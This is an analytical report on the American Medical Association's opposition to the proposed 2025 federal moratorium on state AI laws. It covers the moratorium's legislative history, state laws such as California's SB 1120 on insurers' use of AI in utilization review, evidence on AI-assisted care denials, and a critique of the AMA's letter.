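# The American Medical Association's opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

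## The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the US Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws. They put it in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that dealt mainly with taxes and spending. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May. The Senate rewrote the AI provision in June and removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

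The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, was one of many groups that objected to the ban. It sent a letter to Senate leaders on June 20. The AMA's House of Delegates sets its positions by voting on resolutions and reports. The delegates are physicians and medical students, most of whom represent state medical societies and national specialty societies. The ban mattered to physicians because several states had begun to regulate how insurers and clinics use AI.

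### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law on the same subject where the two conflict or where Congress says it should. Congress often preempts state rules to replace them with federal ones, but it can also preempt them without setting rules of its own. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil found two near precedents for doing this with AI: the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended state control over airline rates, routes and services. Both were far narrower than the moratorium. It would have blocked state rules on privacy, public safety and elections, among other things, with no substantial federal policy to replace them, which Weil called unprecedented.

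An ordinary bill of this kind needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to block a vote. Republicans held only 53 seats, but they could avoid the 60-vote requirement by using budget reconciliation. Senate rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority can pass it. However, the Byrd rule requires the bill to stick to the budget. The Senate adopted this rule after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained in 1985 that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 items that did not belong there.

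The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of "extraneous" matter, two of which bear on the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, whether directly or through the "terms and conditions" on which the government pays out money. It is also extraneous if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects. A senator must object on the floor, and the presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's expert on procedure. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes; otherwise, the bill loses only the offending text. In practice, most of this process happens earlier, in a private review that staff call the "Byrd bath". Both parties argue their case to the parliamentarian, and the majority usually redrafts or drops whatever she advises against.

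Redrafting a provision can make it acceptable under reconciliation. In 2015 Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to repeal the federal requirement that most people hold health insurance. Repealing it along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised against it because she thought the policy change far outweighed the savings. The Senate then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. She allowed this because the penalty was itself a budget item, although some people thought the effect was the same. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried something similar with AI.

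### The House text

Under subsection (c) of the House text, archived in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), no state or local government could "enforce" its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would last ten years from enactment. The section also gives the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI.

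States could have kept their existing AI laws and passed new ones, but no state agency, county or city could have enforced them. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that legislatures would bother to write laws that could not be enforced. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, she also interpreted the ban as covering laws that let private people, such as victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, sue, although the clause mentions enforcement only by states and their subdivisions. She thought a state could still regulate AI that its own government had developed, but not commercial AI that it bought.

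The ban's reach would have depended on its definitions. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" came from a 2020 federal statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. An "AI model" is the software component that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. An "AI system" is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a hospital records system with one AI feature would seem to count.

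The broadest term is "automated decision system". It covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". This includes processes that are not AI in the usual sense, such as a statistical formula that scores insurance claims and flags some for denial, which is how the moratorium threatened state laws on health insurers.

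One of the ban's two exemptions, added late, covered any provision that carries a criminal penalty. It would have let a state prosecute someone for spreading a deepfake, but on Cantwell's reading the victim could not have sued under a state AI law.

The other exemption is harder to follow. A law had to pass three tests to qualify:

1. Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and procurement so as to speed its adoption.
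2. It could place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, for example) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or unless it came from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions.
3. It could charge no fee or bond unless the amount was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

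Some supporters maintained that this exempted laws of general application. The wording does little to support that reading, because the phrase "generally applicable law" appears only in the second test, and the word "and" joins all three tests, so a law must pass all of them. For example, a state malpractice law that holds a doctor to the same standard with or without software would pass the second test but fail the first, because legislators did not enact it to promote AI. Weil concluded that neither the text that passed the House nor the earlier committee version supported the claimed exemption.

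Some general laws might have survived the ban without an exemption. A law needed one only if it "regulates" AI, and a court might have held that malpractice law does not. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, pointed to the courts' presumption against preemption, which could have led judges to confine an ambiguous ban to laws directly about AI. Amba Kak, codirector of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told reporters for The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that one could reasonably read the exceptions to spare a privacy law like California's, but that states could not count on courts to agree. A state would have had to go to court to find out whether the ban covered its law.

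The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The criminal exemption and the words about interstate commerce were both changes made shortly before the vote, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The Senate rewrite and the broadband money

Weil did not expect the House version to get through the Senate. Its $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computers, and he did not see how a ban on state AI laws was a necessary condition of buying them. He compared the ban to the minimum wage increase that Democrats tried to pass through reconciliation in 2021. The parliamentarian judged the increase's budget effects incidental even though they were substantial.

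Senate Republicans seem to have considered the same problem. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released new text that tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explained that a link to federal spending made a favorable ruling more likely. The moratorium's purpose had not changed. The committee majority's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country and that a "patchwork" of conflicting laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

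The grants come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the program. Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel, wrote in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that all 56 states and territories had joined, with allocations from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. By the end of 2024, NTIA had "obligated", or legally committed, all of the money, but states could not draw most of their share without further approvals.

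The June 5 text added $500 million to BEAD and made AI infrastructure a permitted use of the program's money. A new subsection (p) barred NTIA from obligating program funds to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. Subsection (q) contained the moratorium, in almost the same words as the House version. Another amendment let NTIA "deobligate", or take back, grants from states that did not comply. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text in full.

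The Senate version changed the exemptions slightly. It gave "a body of common law" as an example of generally applicable law and no longer required such a law to treat AI and comparable systems alike. But it kept the three tests, still joined by "and", so malpractice law would have faced the same difficulty. It also omitted the exemption for criminal penalties.

Subsection (q) provided that no "eligible entity", the BEAD statute's term for a state or territory, may enforce an AI law. That sentence did not limit the ban to states or territories that took the new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the committee had in effect written another standalone ban, with the same Byrd rule problem as the House version.

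Later in June the committee revised the text again, calling the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tying it more closely to the funding. NTIA would have to spend $25 million of the $500 million negotiating bulk-purchase terms for AI infrastructure, and participating states would have to use those terms or find a deal at least as good. According to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), people familiar with the talks thought this helped the provision through review, since parts of the section now had a small budget effect that the Congressional Budget Office could score. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, the majority also said that "tech-neutral" state laws, such as those on consumer protection, would be safe.

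### What a state risked by refusing

According to the committee, a state would lose little by refusing the new money. It would keep its AI laws and its existing broadband grant but give up its share of the $500 million, which is less than $9 million per state or territory if divided evenly. A state that accepted would get its share and the purchasing discounts but suspend its AI laws for ten years.

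In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the bill used new money worth 1.2 percent of the BEAD program to put conditions on all of it. She used Utah as an example. Utah had a law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and a $317 million allocation that it had not yet committed to internet providers. As Cantwell read the revised text, Utah could not commit that money until it certified that it complied with the pause, even if it never asked for any of the new funding. NTIA could also take the $317 million back and offer it again with the AI condition attached, or give it to states that had agreed to the pause.

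The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) took an intermediate position in *The AI Moratorium*. They agreed with Cantwell that the power to take back grants covered all $42.45 billion, but they thought the direct danger was to states that accepted the moratorium. Such a state could lose its whole broadband grant over a later violation, even an unintentional one. A state that refused was exposed less directly, but if NTIA withdrew its money for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could get it back only by accepting the moratorium.

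Cruz's office conceded part of this, telling the trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast that states could lose existing funds only if they took the extra money (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). The disagreement was therefore about states that refused the money, and on that point the text was at best careless. Weiner pointed out that if the drafters had wanted to reach only the new $500 million, they could have simply cross-referenced it. She also noted that NTIA had rewritten the program's rules on June 9, in the middle of existing grants, and evidently believed it had the authority to do so. A state that needed NTIA's approval for hundreds of millions of dollars had reason to worry about refusing the new money.

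Bullock and Arnold also thought that AI companies could probably sue to block a state from enforcing its AI laws, as airlines had done under the Airline Deregulation Act. If so, a state in the program risked having its laws blocked in court as well as losing a grant.

### The parliamentarian's rulings

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first cleared the Senate provision over the weekend of June 21 but reopened the question within days. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of June 25, and the next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*. Cruz's spokeswoman would not discuss private consultations and accused the Democrats of wishful thinking.

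On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million", according to their release, quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). A ten-year pause on state AI laws could therefore be a condition of receiving the new money, but not of receiving the $42.45 billion.

The parliamentarian's reasons are not public. The Congressional Research Service notes that when senators redraft a provision on her advice, they create no formal precedent. She also appears not to have ruled on lawsuits by private companies. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid term of a grant. They did not think a valid term could give a right to sue to companies that had no part in the grant, and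 they wanted the Senate to make loss of the new money the only penalty.

The ruling allowed Republicans to keep the moratorium in the bill without 60 votes. Opponents could strike it with a simple majority, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat joined them.

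## State laws on AI in insurance decisions and clinical care

The moratorium threatened several state laws, including one in California and one in Texas that regulate how health insurers use AI. State medical associations had promoted both because doctors wanted a person rather than a program to decide whether a patient's care was necessary.

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get their approval before they will pay for a treatment. This is one form of utilization review, in which a payer judges before, during or after treatment whether the care is medically necessary. Software can approve simple requests, set others aside for a human reviewer, or predict how long a patient will need care. The difficult cases for regulators are denials that a program recommended and a person signed.

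### California's SB 1120 and Texas's SB 815

California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) kept that rule and added duties for insurers that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in utilization review. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and the state senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). The law took effect on January 1, 2025.

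Under SB 1120, the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law does not forbid the software from recommending a denial, but it must use the patient's own records and may not rely "solely on a group dataset". Insurers must also describe their use of the software in their written policies, review its performance periodically, and open it to state inspection.

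The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law for "health care service plans", a category that includes health maintenance organizations, and the Department of Insurance enforces it for other health insurers. Both can impose administrative penalties. A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime.

The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called SB 1120 "both prescriptive and vague". One provision requires that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", which could cover almost any mistaken recommendation. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the agency's guidance for insurers, repeats this requirement without explaining it.

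Texas passed a much shorter law, SB 815. Companies that review claims may not let an automated system make, "wholly or partly", an adverse determination, which is a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. They may still use such systems for administrative support and to detect fraud. The state insurance commissioner may inspect their use of automated systems at any time.

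It is unclear whether the word "partly" covers a system that only recommends a denial. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred systems from even suggesting or recommending one. The legislature dropped those words, so an insurer could argue that a recommendation is now allowed as long as a person decides. A regulator could answer that a reviewer who just follows the recommendation has let the system make part of the decision. The Texas Medical Association backed the bill, and in its article *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Pierce interprets the bill as requiring a trained and qualified human reviewer for every adverse determination.

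The Texas House approved SB 815 by 116 votes to 13 on May 24, 2025, two days after the US House passed the moratorium. The governor acted on it on June 20, according to LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB815* (2025). The law took effect in September and applies to health plans issued or renewed from January 2026. If the House version of the moratorium had become law that July, Texas would have lost the power to enforce SB 815 before it took effect.

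### The evidence on AI and denials

The most detailed evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. The report draws on figures for 2019 to 2022 and more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees. It focuses on post-acute care, which patients receive in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals after an acute illness or injury.

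UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The rise was steepest for skilled nursing facilities:

| Share of skilled nursing requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
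| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that automatically approved some requests and sent the rest to human reviewers. Minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

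Also in 2021, the company began moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, a sister company with an algorithm called nH Predict. A naviHealth document projected that one nursing home patient in 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

The 2021 test is the closest the investigation came to direct evidence that software raised denials. The minutes show that clinicians using the model denied more requests, but not whether the extra denials were mistakes. The yearly figures are weaker evidence of cause. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had nearly tripled by 2020, before the test or the move to naviHealth. Humana had a contract with naviHealth throughout the period, and its rate was slightly lower at the end than at the start. CVS had the highest rate every year,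 and it changed little. To isolate the effect of AI, the staff would have needed to compare similar requests reviewed with and without the software. They acknowledged that the decisions could have come from predictive technology or human discretion, and found the pattern troubling either way.

The companies all said that their tools could only approve care and that human reviewers made the final denials. The staff thought that even if this was technically true, employers could press reviewers to follow a recommendation. CVS's reviewers could see the software's results, although the company said it did not direct them to use those results.

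The AMA's evidence came from its December 2024 online survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, 400 in primary care and 600 specialists, drawn from a panel run by the medical website Medscape. Participants had to see patients for at least 20 hours a week and complete prior authorizations in a typical week. Three-quarters reported that denials had increased over the past five years, and 61 percent were concerned that AI "increases/will increase" denial rates.

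This result measures how worried physicians are. In its published questions for the following year's survey, the AMA (2026) asks how "concerned" physicians are and combines what AI is doing now with what it may do later. A physician who had never seen an AI denial could reasonably say they were concerned. Doctors can report how often insurers turn them down, but they usually cannot see how the insurer reached its decision. The later survey, conducted in late 2025, again found six in ten concerned. Only 24 percent of respondents thought that suitably qualified clinicians consistently reviewed medical necessity denials. That finding is more directly relevant to the state laws, but it also measures perception.

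The AMA sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. In its press release on the 2024 survey, *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*, it wrote that critics had accused AI tools of producing denial rates up to 16 times higher than is typical. The North Carolina Medical Society traced this claim to the October 2024 Senate report. That report found that Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was over 16 times its overall denial rate, but the staff had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. The figure therefore compares types of care at one insurer and cannot show whether AI raised denial rates. Lubell (2025), an article on the AMA's news site, also presented the doctors' concern as an established fact in its headline, *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*.

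A state can still reasonably require that a doctor decide and that an inspector have access to the software without first proving that the software caused a rise in denials. Inspection is one of the few ways to find out whether it did.

### A nursing home denial under the House text

Suppose a 60-year-old woman in California breaks her hip, and her doctor requests three weeks in a skilled nursing facility. Her employer has bought coverage from a California health care service plan. The plan's software uses a statistical model built from past patients' records. It predicts that she could recover at home and recommends denying the request. The software is an "automated decision system" under the House text because it issues a recommendation that materially influences a human decision.

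California law places several duties on her plan. The table sets aside the moratorium's exemption for criminal penalties, which complicates the answer.

| Duty on the plan | Kind of rule | Could California have enforced it? |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed physician or other competent professional must make any denial | Older, general | Probably |
| The plan must normally decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases | Older, general | Probably |
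| It must explain a denial in writing and give her doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number | Older, general | Probably |
| The software may not itself deny, delay or modify her care | AI-specific | No |
| The software must use her own clinical information, not group data alone | AI-specific | No |
| The plan must open the software to inspection and review its performance | AI-specific | No |
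| The plan may not use the software to discriminate unlawfully | AI-specific | No, but federal and general state discrimination law could still apply |

The older rules would probably have survived because they govern denials, whether or not a plan uses software. They would not have qualified for the moratorium's exemption for laws that promote AI, so California would have had to persuade a court that the rules did not "regulate" AI. That argument is strong if a physician reviews the woman's case and signs the denial.

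The older rule is weaker if nobody reviews an automated denial. Under that rule, "no individual" other than a qualified clinician may deny care, and a plan could argue that a program is not an individual. It could also argue that using the rule to stop automatic denials would regulate an automated decision system. SB 1120 closes this gap by explicitly covering the software, but that wording also brings it under the moratorium.

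If a plan's physician looked at the software's score and signed a denial in a few seconds, California could still, with the older rules intact, have checked whether the physician was qualified and whether the written reasons fit the plan's clinical criteria. But under the moratorium, the state could not have used SB 1120 to inspect the model or to penalize the plan for relying only on data about other patients.

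The criminal exemption might have preserved more of the law. The House text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), exempted a provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. Since a willful violation by a health care service plan is a crime, California could have argued that it could still enforce all of SB 1120 against this woman's plan. A court might instead have let the state prosecute willful violations but not impose administrative penalties for ordinary ones. The argument would have been harder to make against insurers under the Department of Insurance, because the bill's official summary mentions the crime only for health care service plans. Texas would have had a weaker argument, since SB 815 contains no criminal penalty of its own. The Senate version removed the exemption, so states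 could not have made this argument under it.

### Plans that state law does not reach

If the woman in the example were 70 instead of 60, she would probably have Medicare. By 2023, more than half of those eligible for Medicare were in Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law overrides almost all state regulation of these plans except for licensing and financial solvency, so SB 1120 would not govern a denial by one of them, with or without a moratorium.

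Federal rules give her some protection. Since 2024, a Medicare Advantage plan has been allowed to deny post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, added that plans could use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay but had to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The Senate staff objected that the agency had not explained how plans should keep the prediction from swaying the reviewer. They wanted plans to disclose how they used predictive technology and to adopt rules to keep it from unduly influencing reviewers.

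This limits how far the Senate investigation supports the case against the moratorium. Its figures come entirely from Medicare Advantage, where SB 1120 and SB 815 have little or no force. The figures are a reason to worry about the incentives of these insurers, which also sell state-regulated plans, but they do not measure denials in those plans.

State law also largely does not apply to self-funded plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, though it may hire an insurance company to process them. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 prevents states from regulating these plans as insurers. Most American workers with employer health coverage are in self-funded plans. The same insurance company could therefore use the same software to review two neighbors' requests, while SB 1120 protects only one of them.

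SB 1120 covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, only if doing so does not put federal funding at risk, according to the law firm Proskauer. The state must also obtain any federal approvals it needs. The law applies most firmly to coverage that individuals or employers buy from state-regulated insurers.

### Laws on AI in clinical care

States had also begun to regulate the use of AI in clinics. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, and the law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. Unlike the insurance laws, which protect physicians against payers,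 AB 3030 places duties on physicians themselves.

The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy's *State Legislative Update* (2025) described bills in other states, modeled on Utah's AI law, that would require health care providers or insurers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Illinois went further in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium. Its law bans apps and services from using AI to make therapeutic decisions in mental health care, according to Axios' *How states are policing AI in health care* (2025).

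The House text would have covered these laws more clearly than it covered the older insurance rules, because AB 3030 regulates AI-written messages and the Illinois law restricts AI in therapy. General rules on professional licensing and malpractice might have survived, but they would not have required anyone to tell a patient that AI wrote the message explaining her test results.

### How many laws were at stake

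In December 2024, according to the AMA, California was the only state with a law detailing when health plans could use AI to support medical necessity decisions. By August 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had passed laws on payers' use of AI. The AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reported more than 250 state bills on AI in health care that year, far more than in 2024. Only a small fraction had become law.

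Counts of new state laws on AI in health care for 2025 differ slightly. Manatt, a law and consulting firm, reported 34 laws in 21 states in its *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities In Review*. Axios reported 33 in 21 states, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* lists 33 in 22. These totals include laws on chatbots, disclosure and states' own use of AI, so they overstate how many protect patients from insurers' software. They also include laws that states passed after the moratorium failed.

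The laws had support from both parties. Randi Seigel, a partner at Manatt, told Axios that Republican and Democratic states were borrowing provisions from each other. In July 2025 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, whose members sit on state insurance committees, discussed writing a model law on AI in claims decisions. Speakers for the insurance sector opposed the proposal, according to the AMA's *July 25, 2025* (2025), but the legislators seemed interested in continuing.

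In December 2025, Ohio legislators were considering a bill that would stop insurers from basing coverage decisions "solely" on AI and require them to report their AI use every year. An insurer could comply with the limit on AI decisions by having a person approve the software's recommendation, but that might not satisfy the Texas ban on using a system to decide even "partly."

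## The AMA's letter to the Senate and its argument

James Madara, the AMA's chief executive, wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Charles Schumer, the minority leader, in a letter dated June 20, 2025. The parliamentarian was about to give her first ruling on the moratorium. Madara objected that Congress would block state regulation of AI without creating any federal rules.

### How much of the letter concerned AI

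AI was a small part of the letter. *Senate budget-reconciliation bill risks worsening access to care* (O'Reilly, 2025), an article on the AMA's news site, lists the letter's five topics: Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, Affordable Care Act marketplace coverage, federal loans for medical students, AI, and Medicare payments to physicians. The article discusses Medicaid at length and AI only in three short paragraphs at the end.

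Madara argued the other topics in more detail than AI. For example, he objected to Medicaid work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and pointed out that 6.3 million of the 25.3 million Americans uninsured in 2023 qualified for public coverage but had not enrolled. The AI passages that O'Reilly quotes include no figures or references to particular state laws.

The AMA gave the moratorium even less attention elsewhere. Its press release about the letter covered Medicaid and Medicare pay but not AI. The AMA newsletter *June 20, 2025* listed the moratorium among its concerns but explained only those about Medicaid and Medicare pay. The Becker's Hospital Review trade press report *'Listen to patients and physicians'* recast Madara's point as a concern about the bill's "lack of guardrails for AI in healthcare".

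The AMA had also written to House leaders in May. The part of that letter that O'Reilly repeats is about Medicaid. When the House passed the bill with the moratorium, AMA president Bruce Scott welcomed its increase in Medicare pay, criticized its changes to Medicaid and student loans, and did not mention AI. A week later, the AMA was urging physicians to contact their senators about the bill. The Minnesota Medical Association's *AMA Urges Docs to Protect Medicaid by Contacting Congress* (2025) relayed the appeal, which put Medicaid and marketplace coverage first.

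The AMA's statement on the Senate vote also did not mention AI. The AMA's *July 11, 2025* (2025) summarized the new law under four headings, which were the letter's five topics without AI. These later omissions are weak evidence of the AMA's priorities, because the Senate had already removed the moratorium. The omissions in May and on June 20 are stronger evidence, because the moratorium was still in the bill when the AMA chose to discuss other topics.

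### The steps of the argument

Madara's argument, as O'Reilly quotes it, runs as follows:

1. The bill would ban states from regulating AI.
2. It would do so "without additional federal action to create guardrails" on how AI is designed, developed and deployed.
3. Health care AI would therefore lack clear and consistent legal requirements, including any AI used in federal programs.
4. Federal agencies using unregulated AI could misuse or disclose patients' health information, and federal payers could deny critical care.
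5. Such things had already happened and had harmed "real patients".

He concluded that federal guardrails were a "critical need that remains unaddressed".

The second step makes the objection conditional. Madara opposed a ban that came without federal rules, which leaves open whether the AMA would accept one that included them. He may have opposed any ban and thought the missing federal rules made this one worse, but the conditional reading fits better because he ended by asking for federal action, not for states to keep their powers.

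Unlike the AMA, state insurance regulators objected to the loss of state authority itself. Their association, the NAIC, opened its own letter to the Senate by pointing to more than 150 years of state insurance regulation.

The condition is also vague. If Congress had paired the moratorium with a federal law that only required insurers to disclose their use of AI, that law would have been a limited guardrail. But Californians would have lost SB 1120's requirement that a clinician make the decision and gained only a notice. Madara's argument doesn't establish whether the AMA should have accepted that arrangement.

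### Why the federal examples are a weak fit

The moratorium would have restricted states, but Madara's examples of harm involved federal agencies and federal payers. Under the Constitution, states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. State insurance laws do not govern traditional Medicare and barely apply to Medicare Advantage. If a federal agency's AI was badly regulated in June 2025, passing the moratorium would not have changed the AI or the rules it was under.

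Madara may have chosen his examples with the House version in mind. It combined the moratorium with money for the Commerce Department to buy commercial AI, so a warning about unregulated AI in federal departments was a natural response. The Senate version, which he was writing about, had moved the money to broadband. Even as an objection to the House version, though, the warning is a reason to improve federal rules on what agencies buy and only a weak reason to keep state laws.

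Medicaid is a partial exception because the states run it and share its cost with the federal government. A state AI law can therefore sometimes cover Medicaid plans, as SB 1120 does under certain conditions. If Madara counted Medicaid among the "federal programs", the moratorium could have removed some protection from Medicaid patients. However, "federal payers" more naturally means programs such as Medicare and the health systems for veterans and the military.

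On a more charitable reading, the examples from federal programs are a warning of what happens when payers use AI under few specific rules, and the moratorium would have put state-regulated insurers in a similar position. This argument by analogy is reasonable, but the quoted passages do not make it. It also depends on evidence that AI caused wrongful denials in federal programs, and the best available evidence, from Medicare Advantage, does not isolate the software's effect.

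Madara's argument therefore gives good support to the conclusions that Congress should not suspend state rules without replacing them, and that federal programs need their own AI rules whatever happens to state law. It gives much less support to any particular state law.

### The AMA's case for state rules on insurers

The AMA made a stronger case for state rules on July 17, sixteen days after the Senate removed the moratorium, when it addressed the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which was considering a model law for states. In the presentation, *Model act on insurer's use of AI*, Carroll (2025), a senior AMA attorney, argued that insurers need to get decisions right the first time because so few patients and doctors challenge a denial.

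Only 20 percent of the physicians in the AMA's survey said they always appealed denials. The rest said they expected the appeal to fail, lacked the resources, or had a patient whose condition was too urgent to wait. Carroll also cited figures from KFF, a health policy research organization, showing that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage and won 81.7 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned fewer than one in ten denials.

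The figures suggest that appeals leave many bad decisions uncorrected, although the share of all denials that were wrong is probably lower than 82 percent, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. In another KFF survey that Carroll cited, about a quarter of patients whose claims were denied had significant delays in treatment, and 24 percent reported that their health declined. Rules that apply before a denial, such as mandatory review by a physician, could prevent some of this harm.

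Carroll's appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, so they have the same limitation as Madara's examples. The difference is that Carroll was asking for rules from legislators who have authority over commercial insurers, and could show that states were already writing them. Besides SB 1120, the presentation described four laws:

| Law | Main requirement, as Carroll summarized it | Mentions AI? |
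|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 2472 (2024) | Only clinical peers may deny care as medically unnecessary | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review each such denial and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | No |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | AI must use the patient's own history and may not replace a clinician's judgment; the state insurance commissioner receives information on whether AI was used in a denial | Yes |
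| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care; plans must disclose their use of it | Yes |

The Illinois and Arizona rules, as Carroll described them, apply to any denial, whether or not software was involved. Like California's older rules, they would have been more likely to survive the moratorium than laws that mention AI.

### State laws that loosen the rules on clinical AI

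The AMA has reason to defend state authority over AI in clinics, because states license physicians and the AMA's policy is that insurers should pay for a health care AI system only if it complies with state licensing and medical practice laws, among others. It also has reason to be wary of that authority, because a state can relax those laws.

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for private practice physicians, gave the example of Utah, where a company called Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently under a pilot project with a state office. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, had also written a model bill for an autonomous AI provider. Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution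 cited both the failed moratorium and a later executive order against state AI laws as background.

Madara could have objected that the moratorium was lopsided for physicians, since it would have suspended many state limits on clinical AI while leaving states free to remove others. The exemption for laws that promote AI would probably have let Utah continue its pilot, in which software renews prescriptions, but California could not have enforced its requirement that clinics label AI-written messages.

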